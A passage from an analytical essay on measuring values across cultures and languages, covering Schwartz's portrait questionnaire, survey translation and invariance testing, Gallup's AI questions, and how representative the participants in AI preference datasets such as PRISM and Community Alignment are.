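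*Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, 2001) tested the portraits on representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. In each group, the values were related to one another much as the model predicts. Among 200 Israeli students who completed both questionnaires, the two scores for each value correlated at between 0.44 and 0.70.

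Among Black South Africans and the Ugandan girls, the analysis still did not clearly separate a few of the values, although the portraits did much better there than the abstract list had. Internal consistency was also low for several values, falling to 0.37 for tradition, when researchers often want at least 0.7. That figure comes from the Israeli students, so little schooling can't explain it. Schwartz attributes the low consistency to measuring each value with only two to four items, which deliberately cover different aspects of it. The students' answers were fairly stable over two weeks, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88.

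The short European version had a related problem. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, note that the ten values were hard to tell apart in early tests. Schwartz suggests that researchers who don't need such fine distinctions combine neighbouring values into four broader groups.

A portrait usually has two sentences but allows only one answer. A mother who wants money for school fees but has no interest in expensive things has no good way to answer the portrait of the man who wants both. *Towards greater validity in Schwartz's portrait values indicator* (2016) describes an experiment that split the sentences into separate items. The results were mixed, and they reveal little about people who never finished primary school because the participants were 113 university students in Austria and South Africa.

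Portraits don't prevent yes-saying either, because a respondent can say that every portrait is like her. The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average across all the items from her score on each value. Suppose one woman gives tradition a 5 and averages 5.2 overall, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3.1. After the subtraction, tradition scores −0.2 for the first woman and +0.9 for the second, so it matters more to the second relative to her other values. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly they hold values in general.

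With scale use taken into account, South Africans with more schooling gave somewhat more weight to self-direction (a correlation of 0.17) and less to conformity (−0.18) and tradition (−0.13). These correlations are weak, but they mean a sample without unschooled people would probably understate support for conformity and tradition in South Africa, even if everyone in it understood every question.

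### Pictures, counters and stories

A portrait simplifies the question, but the respondent still has to answer on a six-point scale. Survey teams can make the scale easier to grasp by showing a row of faces or circles of increasing size. Gallup's World Poll has long asked people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, for the worst possible life, to 10, for the best. An interviewer can also give the respondent ten beans to divide between two options, with more going to the one she prefers.

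Beans let a respondent see her whole answer and change it before the interviewer writes it down. But a five–five split might mean that she finds the options equally good, that she doesn't understand them, or that an even division seems polite. A ladder helps only if people think of "more" as "higher". None of these aids makes the question itself clearer. In the audio interviews in Malawi and Liberia, women answered by tapping pictures, and some still got very simple questions wrong.

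Pictures can also replace the statements. When 7- to 11-year-olds in six countries answered a picture-based questionnaire, their answers broadly fit the structure that Schwartz's model predicts. This is encouraging for using pictures with people who can't read, but the countries included Germany and New Zealand, where nearly all children that age go to school and are used to worksheets.

People who understand a rating scale may still use it differently. Anchoring vignettes are meant to reveal this. The interviewer describes an invented person, say Amina, who visits her mother every week and gives her a tenth of her wages. Respondents rate Amina's sense of family duty and then their own. If two women both give themselves a 4, but one gives Amina a 5 and the other gives her a 3, the first considers herself less dutiful than Amina and the second considers herself more dutiful.

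In a well-known use of this method, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the characters in the stories.

The method works only if respondents judge the character by the standard they apply to themselves and all understand the story the same way. The second condition is especially doubtful for values. If daughters in one region normally live with their mothers, a weekly visit may sound like neglect there and like devotion elsewhere. The two groups then differ in what they think duty requires, which may be the very difference the survey was meant to measure. Stories also lengthen the interview and give the listener more to remember.

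Researchers can also build a questionnaire from local ideas of what people are like. *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory* derives its traits from Khoekhoegowab, a language spoken mainly in Namibia, and notes that the Big Five came from studies of words in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. A local questionnaire may make more sense to the people who answer it, but its scores have no direct counterpart in other countries.

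### Gallup's questions about AI

Before adding questions on AI to its 2026 World Poll, Gallup used cognitive interviews to find out how people understood its drafts. In a cognitive interview, a person answers a question, and the researcher then asks what she took it to mean, what she thought about and how she arrived at her answer. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews in November and December 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, some of whom used AI.

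Gallup's draft definition described AI as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking. In all four countries, it confused people more than it helped them. Most thought of AI as chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". The final wording, like Schwartz's portraits, replaces the abstract with the concrete. It lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country.

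Gallup also asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many refused to choose. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant was not very worried personally but was worried about jobs for people early in their careers. The final questionnaire has a separate yes/no question for each feeling, so people can report both.

Asking about each feeling separately lets people report mixed feelings, but it brings back the problem of acquiescence. A respondent who says yes to both "happy" and "worried" may feel both, or she may say yes to everything. Either/or questions prevent acquiescence but force ambivalent people to pick one answer.

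People who had heard of AI but never used it still often gave considered answers. One Indian nonuser explained that AI tools improve with more training data. This is some evidence that people without experience of chatbots can do more than guess. But 48 interviews can't show how common such answers are, and Lau and Nugroho don't report how much schooling the participants had. Gallup planned to keep checking during the main survey how well nonusers understood the questions.

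Results from the first 37 of about 140 countries came out in September. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern overall, though worry is high in Western countries. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of adults in the median country had heard of AI tools.

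Gallup skips the questions on use and attitudes for people who haven't heard of AI. That is sensible, but it means the results describe only people who know of AI. If 81 per cent of a country's adults know of AI and 60 per cent of those expect it to improve their lives, the optimists are a majority of the people who answered but only 49 per cent of all adults.

The question's format may also affect the result. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, offered a middle option. In the median country, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent were more excited. This seems more negative than Gallup's result, but the countries and wording also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also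 found excitement and nervousness nearly equal and often present in the same people.

In Pew's survey, people with less education and people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. A survey that missed them would overstate the public's enthusiasm for it.

### Comparing two long written answers

Asking people to choose between two model answers avoids some of these difficulties. They don't have to agree or disagree with a statement or learn a scale, so it doesn't matter if they interpret "strongly" differently. Some developers also ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is, which requires a scale again.

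But the guidelines often contain abstractions like those that confused Gallup's participants. "Choose the more helpful and less harmful answer" requires a person to define two broad terms and decide what to do when they conflict. A more concrete instruction would be "Your neighbour has this problem. Which advice would you want her to hear?" In the case of the widowed mother, a person could answer this with some knowledge of families and very little knowledge of AI.

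Length is harder to deal with. A project could follow Schwartz's example and reduce each 300-word answer to a 40-word summary of its advice, which would cut the listening time from four minutes to about half a minute. But people might then be judging something else, because a summary omits the tone, the caveats and the order of the points. A developer who trains a model on the full answers needs judgements that apply to them. To check whether the summaries change people's choices, the project can randomly assign half of a group of good readers to the full answers and half to the summaries. If 70 per cent choose the full answer about a daughter's duty but only 55 per cent choose its summary, the summary has left out something that mattered to readers.

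Ambivalent people need a way to say so. Suppose that 42 per cent prefer the duty answer, 18 per cent prefer the other and 40 per cent find them equally good. If the task forces a choice and the undecided split evenly, the duty answer gets 62 per cent and a reward lead of 0.49. If the developer offers a "both equally good" option and then discards those answers, the duty answer gets 70 per cent and a lead of 0.85. Because the same opinions can produce different rewards, the developer has to decide how to count ties before training the reward model.

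Repeating a few comparisons later in the session, with the answers in the opposite order, serves a similar purpose to a pair of opposite statements. People who pick at random contradict themselves half the time. If 15 per cent of the repeated choices are contradictory, and people who aren't guessing always give the same answer, about 30 per cent of people are guessing. Suppose the duty answer gets 64 per cent overall. Guessers contribute 15 points of that and the other 70 per cent of people contribute 49, so 70 per cent of those who aren't guessing prefer the duty answer. The correction raises the duty answer's reward lead from 0.58 to 0.85.

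Correcting for guessing assumes that people who guess would have the same preferences as everyone else if the task were clearer. That may be wrong, but the common alternative, discarding inconsistent annotators, relies on the same assumption. If the people who guess are mostly those with little schooling, the project should estimate their guessing rate separately and simplify the task before concluding that their community is divided.

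## Translation and comparability across languages

A question that people understand in one language still has to mean the same thing in the others. A poor translation can make two populations with the same values seem to hold very different ones, and neither weighting nor a larger sample will reveal the mistake.

### Translation by a team

Large projects such as the European Social Survey increasingly follow TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a procedure that Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*. Two translators either translate the whole questionnaire independently or each translate part of it. They then meet a reviewer to compare the drafts and keep one version, combine the two or write a new one. An adjudicator makes the final decisions. The team tests the result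 on a few people before fieldwork and records what it did.

Two independent drafts are useful because a single translator may not notice that a word can be translated in more than one way. English questionnaires often ask people to rate their health as "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" or "poor". National surveys have translated "fair" as a word meaning "average" in Chinese and "somewhat poor" in Swedish, according to a chapter by Lee, Hu and colleagues in Sha and Gabel's *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (2020). Both translations are defensible, but people in the same middling health may choose different answers depending on which one they read.

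Documenting a survey's translation lets outsiders find mistakes later, and *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr and Zabal, 2020) sets out what the record should contain. The World Values Survey publishes most of its local-language questionnaires. This allowed the sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing for the political science site Good Authority, to trace some very strange results to the wording of the questions.

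### What back-translation catches and misses

Back-translation is an older check in which a second translator puts the translated questionnaire back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the original. That person doesn't need to know the other language, which makes the method attractive to a head office.

One World Values Survey question asks whether "having the army rule" would be a good way to govern the country. In Albania in 1998, five sixths of respondents said it would. In 2002 only one eighth did. Kurzman found that the wording had changed in between:

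| | Albanian wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Të kesh rregulla të ushtrisë | Having military rules |
| 2002 | Të kesh regjim ushtarak | Having a military regime |

A literal back-translation of the 1998 version would show that it concerns rules, not who governs. But a back-translator who prefers smooth English, or who guesses at the original, might write "having military rule". The English would then look correct even though the Albanian was still wrong.

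The 2002 version would pass the check, since "military regime" is close enough to "army rule". But "regime" often sounds hostile in English, and a reviewer who doesn't know Albanian can't tell whether "regjim" does too. Two Albanian translators could discuss that in a review meeting. Some of the fall in support may also be real, because Albania had come close to civil war in 1997.

Back-translation would almost certainly have exposed the translation errors in Vietnam's 2001 questionnaire. One item read "Vai trò của quân đội", which means "the role of the military", and 99 per cent of respondents approved, compared with about a third in 2006. Support for a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections fell from 99 to 9 per cent, but the 2001 wording had left out parliament and elections. Kurzman couldn't find the 2006 questionnaire, but a better translation is a far more likely explanation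 than such a rapid change in opinion.

Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, tested back-translation on documents from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the originals, they flagged different problems. Native speakers who read the actual translations found many faults that back-translation had hidden, and some of the faults it had flagged were false alarms. cApStAn, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, points out that formal and informal words for "you" both come back into English as "you", and that over-literal translations tend to score well. The company sells translation services, but its examples are easy to check. Behr and Hanke (2019) caution that, when methods are compared, a good team may outperform a back-translator because of who is on it.

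Correcting a translation error can make answers harder to compare with earlier ones. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), the World Values Survey reuses the previous wave's translation for repeated questions so that changes over time reflect opinion and not wording. This can also preserve errors. Indonesians rated "clear rules concerning the armed forces" in 2001 and the same phrase without "clear" in 2006, and about 95 per cent approved both times. A team can correct the wording without losing the trend by giving a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one.

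### Interviews in a second or third language

The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language that is the first language of at least 15 per cent of a country's population. Liu and colleagues counted more than 50 language versions in its latest wave. But in a country of 200 million people, the rule allows a team to leave out a language with 29 million native speakers. If a country has ten languages of equal size, the rule requires a translation into none of them. Speakers of smaller languages must then answer in a second language, rely on the interviewer to translate, or drop out.

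Lau, Eckman and colleagues examined 53,596 Afrobarometer interviews from 36 African countries in another chapter of Sha and Gabel's book. Respondents had 414 home languages, and interviewers used 104. In Kenya, 13 per cent of interviews were in the respondent's first language, compared with 19 per cent in Cameroon and Mozambique. In 86 per cent of Kenyan interviews, the respondent and interviewer spoke a language that was not the first language of either, usually Swahili or English.

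A mismatch doesn't always mean poor understanding, since 61 per cent of Kenyan adults speak three or more languages. Some respondents and interviewers who shared a first language also chose another, perhaps because it seemed more suitable for an official-looking survey. Younger, male, urban and better-educated people were more likely to do this. Most African languages have no word for "democracy", so Afrobarometer trains interviewers to use a more widely spoken language for such questions. The data record only one language per interview, so they don't show any switching.

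When interviewers translate questions themselves, each in effect uses a slightly different questionnaire. *The Effects of Questionnaire Translation on Demographic Data and Analysis* (Weinreb and Sana, 2009) examines Kenya's 1998 Demographic and Health Survey, in which interviewers did this in 23 per cent of interviews. The effects were moderate for single questions but larger in analyses of how several answers were related, possibly because misunderstandings that cancel out in an average can still obscure the relationship between two answers. Questions about the household were especially vulnerable, perhaps because people differ over who belongs to it. Interviews were not randomly assigned to improvised translation, so other differences between these interviews and the rest may explain part of the result.

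Translating two 300-word model answers on the spot would be much harder than translating a question about household size. A feedback project could instead record the answers once in each language, so that all participants who speak that language hear the same words.

### When bilingual people change their answers

Researchers can isolate the effect of language by recruiting bilingual people and randomly choosing the language of each interview. An American survey used this method with 332 Latinos who used English and Spanish about equally. Lee and colleagues found that those interviewed in Spanish were more likely to "strongly agree" with all ten statements about family closeness. For "Things work well for us as a family", 70 per cent strongly agreed in Spanish and 55 per cent in English.

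Lee and colleagues suggest that speaking Spanish brings Latino family norms to mind and encourages extreme answers. A simpler explanation is that the translation changed "strongly agree" to "mayormente de acuerdo", roughly "mostly in agreement", which is easier to accept. When the same people rated their language skills, those interviewed in Spanish generally chose the top answer, "excelente", less often than those interviewed in English chose "excellent". This counts against a general tendency to pick extremes when answering in Spanish.

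Rhee and Yang, in *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, gave 1,549 Kenyans an online survey in either English or Swahili. People who got the English version scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on political knowledge and reported more voting but less protesting. Random assignment should have made past behaviour similar in both groups, so the language probably changed what people reported. Rhee and Yang attribute this to Kenyans associating English with formal politics and Swahili with everyday life. Language made no clear difference to whether people identified more as Kenyans or as members of their ethnic group. The analysis excluded people who didn't finish or who failed a check question, which could have unbalanced the groups if one version was harder.

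A feedback project can run the same kind of trial. Suppose 55 per cent of bilingual Kenyans choose the answer about a daughter's duty when they read both answers in English, and 65 per cent choose it when they read them in Swahili. If a second, independent Swahili translation also produces 65 per cent, a translation error is unlikely to be the cause. The Swahili choices may then be the right ones for training a model that answers in Swahili. But bilingual people tend to have more schooling than people who speak only one language, so the size of the effect may differ in the wider population.

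### Three levels of comparability

Researchers can also look for translation problems in the answers themselves if several questions measure the same value. They assume that each answer depends on the value like this:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the value being measured, and the intercept is how high people tend to answer regardless of that value. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) defines three levels of measurement invariance, each of which permits more comparison than the one before.

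| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | The general structure of the value |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Countries' average scores |

Suppose that in two countries, older people value family duty one point more than younger people do. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the generation gap will look twice as large in the first. If the loadings are equal but a milder translation raises one country's intercept by half a point, the generation gaps will match, but people in that country will seem to value family duty more than they do. When only some questions have unequal loadings or intercepts, researchers often accept partial invariance, which requires at least two comparable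 questions per value.

Davidov and De Beuckelaer applied these tests to the 21-item version of Schwartz's portraits in two rounds of the European Social Survey. Countries that used the same language were more comparable than countries that used different ones. Davidov and De Beuckelaer also cite a study of one multinational company's employees in which average scores were comparable among English-speaking countries, among Dutch-speaking areas and among German-speaking areas, but never across languages. Translation may not be the only reason, because places that share a language often share much of their culture too.

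Even a set of questions that passes the scalar test may have a translation problem. The test detects only questions whose answers shift relative to the others. If "mayormente de acuerdo" raises the answers to all ten family questions by the same amount, the test will miss it, and the analyst will mistake the shift for stronger family feeling. The test also can't check a single question, such as the one about army rule.

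### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Many political scientists use the World Values Survey to rank countries by their values and to explain why some are more democratic. One popular measure is Christian Welzel's emancipative values index. It combines 12 questions about independence in children, gender equality, people's say in public life, and the acceptability of abortion, divorce and homosexuality.

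Alemán and Woods, in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), tested Welzel's index of emancipative values and older indexes by Ronald Inglehart, and concluded that they were not comparable across the survey's full range of countries. Sokolov, in *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), concluded much the same about Welzel's index using data from 99 countries. If they are right, a country's rank may partly reflect how its people understood the questions.

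Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues replied in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that the standard is too strict. They see the index as a sum of parts, much as a cost-of-living index adds up rent and food, so its questions needn't be closely related. They also argue that countries fail the tests because of simple arithmetic. If half of people in one country say yes to each of two questions, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. If 95 per cent of people in another country say yes to one question and half to the other, it can't exceed 0.23. The loadings will differ even if everyone understands the questions perfectly. They show that the index is closely related to democracy and other things it should predict, despite failing the tests.

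In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman and colleagues replied that there is little theoretical justification for treating values as a sum of parts. On the arithmetic, they point to versions of the tests designed for answers with only a few categories. These estimate the correlation between the underlying attitudes, which the ceiling on the scale doesn't limit in the same way. The estimates can still be rough when nearly everyone agrees. In a sample of 1,200, only 60 people would have said no to the first question.

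They also object that measurement errors can produce the expected correlations. For example, if people in poorer countries misunderstand more questions, and poorer countries are less democratic, an index can correlate with democracy without measuring any real difference in values. Kurzman quotes Inglehart and Welzel's remark that one weak correlation involving pro-democracy values existed only because of Vietnam, where the questionnaire was mistranslated. Removing the bad data would have helped their wider argument, but the case shows that one faulty questionnaire can create a correlation across countries.

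In a further reply, Welzel and colleagues maintained that failing a test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. That seems right, but a good correlation with democracy doesn't prove that they understood them the same way. The two sides still disagree about whether the questions in a value index must be related at all, and about how much failed tests distort rankings in practice. For any given comparison, how badly a test fails matters more than whether it fails. A half-point error in the intercept could erase a 0.3-point gap between two countries but not a 3-point gap.

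### Machine translation

Machine translation could make many more language versions affordable. The best test of how it affects people's answers is *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, in which 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists each produced a German version of the same English questionnaire. Some translated from scratch and others corrected a machine translation. About 250 people then answered each version online.

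Average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Versions that began with a machine translation varied less and produced results closer to those of the official translation. But when translators overlooked a machine error, it biased the results systematically. Unlike a human translator's slip, a machine error can appear in every draft, in which case comparing drafts won't reveal it. A team can reduce this risk by having at least one translator work from scratch.

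Sorato and Zavala-Rojas compared German translations by GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, with a TRAPD team's. The model handled most of the 26 survey items well but made errors in job titles, instructions to interviewers and some answer scales. It translated the "extremely" in "extremely important" as "extrem", which can suggest excess in German; the team chose "äußerst". Five native speakers generally preferred the team's versions but favoured the model's for five items. Giving the model examples from earlier questionnaires improved its translations more than anything else the researchers tried.

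Some researchers already use machine translation in fieldwork. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study of how people try to tell whether they are talking to an AI, the UK's AI Security Institute machine-translated its survey into Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. It checked the translations with back-translation and by asking participants how clear the text was. The checks were sensible, but the participants came from an online panel and the languages are among the world's most widely spoken.

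Languages with little digital text are harder for models to translate. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate passages into other languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on routes through widely used languages but below 50 on routes through languages with few resources. A score below 80 normally means a person should review the translation. Some routes pass through several languages, so a single translation may be better than these scores imply. But round trips can miss the same errors as back-translation, and a model may reverse its own mistake on the way back, so that the score doesn't reflect it. The scores closely matched users' ratings of the models, but that comparison covered only seven large languages.

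Automatic scoring of translations is unreliable for small languages. *The Serendipity of Claude AI* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude on the 13 national languages of Mali. Its translations were impressive for a model with no special training in these languages, but they weren't good enough for the languages with the least text. Automatic quality scores sometimes failed badly, so human judges were necessary. Having language models answer the questionnaire can't replace those judges. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models respond to official and machine-translated wording much alike, whereas people's answers varied between German versions.

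A good written translation may be of little use for a language that people mostly speak rather than write. Lau and colleagues note that interviewers may speak their mother tongue fluently but prefer to read English or Swahili, which tempts them to improvise. A team can have a native speaker record the questions, using a machine translation as one draft if it is good enough. It can then pretest the recording in cognitive interviews like Gallup's, and another bilingual speaker who hasn't seen the original can translate people's explanations of the questions for the team.

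## Who took part in the main AI feedback datasets

The first widely used preference datasets came from very few people. Twenty-eight people in the United States supplied more than 80 per cent of the choices in an early Anthropic dataset. OpenAI hired about 40 people to train a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who later answered questions about themselves, nearly half were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and 17 had a university degree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles these figures and draws on a much wider range of people.

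Later projects include Community Alignment, a much larger set of choices in five languages, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Two others collect opinions about AI instead of choices between model answers. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a recurring online survey, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* mostly by phone. Both surveys offer evidence of what people around the world want from AI.

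| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Global Dialogues | UNDP survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 annotators | About 1,075 per round | About 1,000 per country |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 | 50 to 70 | 21 |
| Recruitment | Prolific, an online panel | A data-labelling platform | Prolific | Phone; web panels in two countries |
| Conditions for taking part | Laptop or desktop, fluent English | Internet access, some English | Internet access | A phone, or internet access in two countries |
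| Schooling | 3% had not finished secondary school | In India, 15% had secondary schooling at most | Not part of its index | Quotas |
| Urban share | Not recorded | Not balanced | About 92% (inferred below) | No quota |
| What "representative" or "balanced" covers | Age, gender and ethnicity in the US and UK | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 annotators | "The globe" | Age, gender and education in each country |

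### PRISM

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. None lived in India or Nigeria, although nine were born in India and 19 in Nigeria. Forty-eight per cent of participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent this by opening separate studies in 33 other countries and setting quotas to get a similar number of participants from each world region. But researchers can't fill a quota when a panel has few members in a region. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 from the Middle East were born in Israel. Half of all participants were not religious, and only 31 described themselves as Muslim.

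The American and British samples were meant to have 300 people each and to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. They did not match the census on schooling. Across the whole dataset, 59 per cent of participants had a university degree and 43 people had not completed secondary school. If half of a target population had not completed secondary school, weighting the sample to match would mean counting each of those 43 people about 17 times, which would reduce the effective sample size from 1,500 to about 167.

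The equipment rule probably excluded more people than the language rule in some places. According to the consent form, the task didn't work on mobile devices, so even the minority of South Asian adults who own a smartphone would also have needed a computer. Participants had fairly little to read. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The answers averaged 89 words, although the models had instructions to stay within 50.

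PRISM provides some evidence that who is recruited affects how models rank. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied widely between random samples of 100 people, and only 60 participants were born in Asia, so these shifts could be due to chance.

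In a better test, Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew groups of Americans from the dataset, let each group choose its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. When only white participants chose, the chosen model seemed fine for the population as a whole but was worse for people who weren't white. No model was a participant's first choice more than 45 per cent of the time.

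Researchers still train models on PRISM. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings to a generic one, but tailoring a model to each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. This could mean that people in general want much the same from a chatbot, or only that English speakers who join Prolific and return two years later do.

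### Community Alignment

The paper that introduced Community Alignment reports two studies with different participants, and only the second produced the dataset. The first was a survey for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 prompts and chose among four answers to each. Zhang and colleagues describe these samples as nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States.

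They don't explain how YouGov drew the Indian and Brazilian samples. YouGov usually relies on online panels. If it did so here, matching on education meant finding panel members with little schooling, who may differ a good deal from their neighbours. The Indian sample may also overrepresent English speakers. About half the participants chose to read the task in English and the rest in Hindi, but only about one person in ten reported speaking English in India's 2011 census.

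The 233,319 comparisons came from the second study, for which a data-labelling platform hired 3,603 annotators at $28 to $90 an hour. The target population was each country's users of generative AI, not all adults. The platform received target shares for age, gender, ethnicity and education but couldn't meet them. Zhang and colleagues then recruited a second wave from underrepresented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

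| All annotators | India | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,192 | 703 | 672 |
| Post-secondary graduates or above | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| Secondary schooling at most | 15% | 17% | 8% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 74% | 51% | 42% |
| Men | 69% | 56% | 55% |

Most of the Indian annotators had been to college, like the Facebook users in the Indian vaccination survey, although few Indian adults have. Balancing on age, gender and ethnicity lowers the share of graduates only from 82 to 74 per cent. The category "secondary schooling at most" also combines people who finished school with people who never went, so an analyst can't tell whether the dataset includes anyone without schooling.

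All annotators had to read instructions in English, even though 66 per cent of the comparisons are in other languages. Those who explained their choices also had to write in English so that the platform's managers could check their work. These requirements excluded Hindi speakers who knew no English from the Hindi task. Annotators in India worked in either Hindi or English, although the dataset classes 26 per cent of them as Dravidian, a group whose main languages include Tamil and Telugu.

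Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and some never finished.

### Candidate answers that were too alike

Zhang and colleagues also found that people can only choose among the answers they see, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. If every answer about the widowed mother is that the couple should set boundaries, someone who believes a daughter should take her in can't express that view.

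To measure how often this happens, they used the two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to parents, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, centered on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. For most of the 60 everyday prompts in the YouGov study, participants saw an answer from each end of one dimension, a balanced answer and a model's ordinary answer.

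In all five countries, participants' choices were spread between traditional and secular-rational values, and between survival and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model independently produced four answers to a prompt, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that expressed survival values.

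If a developer collects 1,000 choices this way, about 850 will not have offered a traditional answer, so they can't be used to tell whether people would have preferred one. A reward model can still learn from those choices that people like clear or friendly answers.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with an answer expressing traditional values rose to 60 per cent, and the share with one expressing survival values rose to 53 per cent.

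They also tested what models could learn from each kind of set. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always prefers one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. They trained Llama models on its choices, then measured how often GPT-4o rated the trained model more traditional than the original. A result of 50 per cent means training made no difference. The table gives results for the smaller model, trained directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

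| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's original answers, 21 models | Answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual methods can't learn these preferences from PRISM's answers. Several results are clearly above 50 per cent, so it would be fairer to say that the methods learn them weakly. But the advantage of varied answers is large, and it is hard to attribute to an imperfect judge, because the same judge labelled and scored all three datasets.

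The spread among the human participants is less certain. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, perhaps seven on each, and the analysis dropped cases where they picked the model's ordinary answer. With five choices left on a dimension, someone picking at random would have a 42 per cent chance of scoring either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, where 0.5 is balanced. Some of the variety within countries may be chance. The models' scores would vary less anyway because they were averaged over all the prompts, but chance doesn't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

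Differences between the five countries were small, even though these dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips, don't bring out national differences. Another possibility is that people who answer online surveys in India and Italy are more alike than Indians and Italians in general.

### Global Dialogues and its representativeness index

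CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* says that Global Dialogues surveys "a representative sample of the globe" every other month. It reports that 67 per cent of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Only 76 per cent of the world's population is online, so nearly nine in ten internet users would have to use AI this way for the figure to be true of everyone. The figure more plausibly describes people who take paid surveys on Prolific.

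Hadfield, who works with CIP, has tested the claim himself with the Global Representativeness Index. With p for a group's share of the sample and q for its share of the population, the index is

1 − ½ Σ|p − q|

It runs from 0, when the sample and population have no groups in common, to 1, when every share matches. Halving the sum avoids counting each misplaced person twice, once in the group that has too many and once in the group that has too few. Here is a small invented example:

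| | Population (q) | Sample (p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural women | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Rural men | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Urban women | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Urban men | 20% | 10% | 10 |

The differences add up to 60 points, so the index is 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. The same sample would score 1 if grouped only by sex, because women make up half of both the sample and the population, and 0.90 if grouped only by residence. The shortage of rural women shows up only when people are grouped by both.

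Global Dialogues shows the same pattern. Over seven rounds, its scores averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for country, sex and age combined. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79 on that last measure, because it is too small to fill 2,699 groups in the right proportions.

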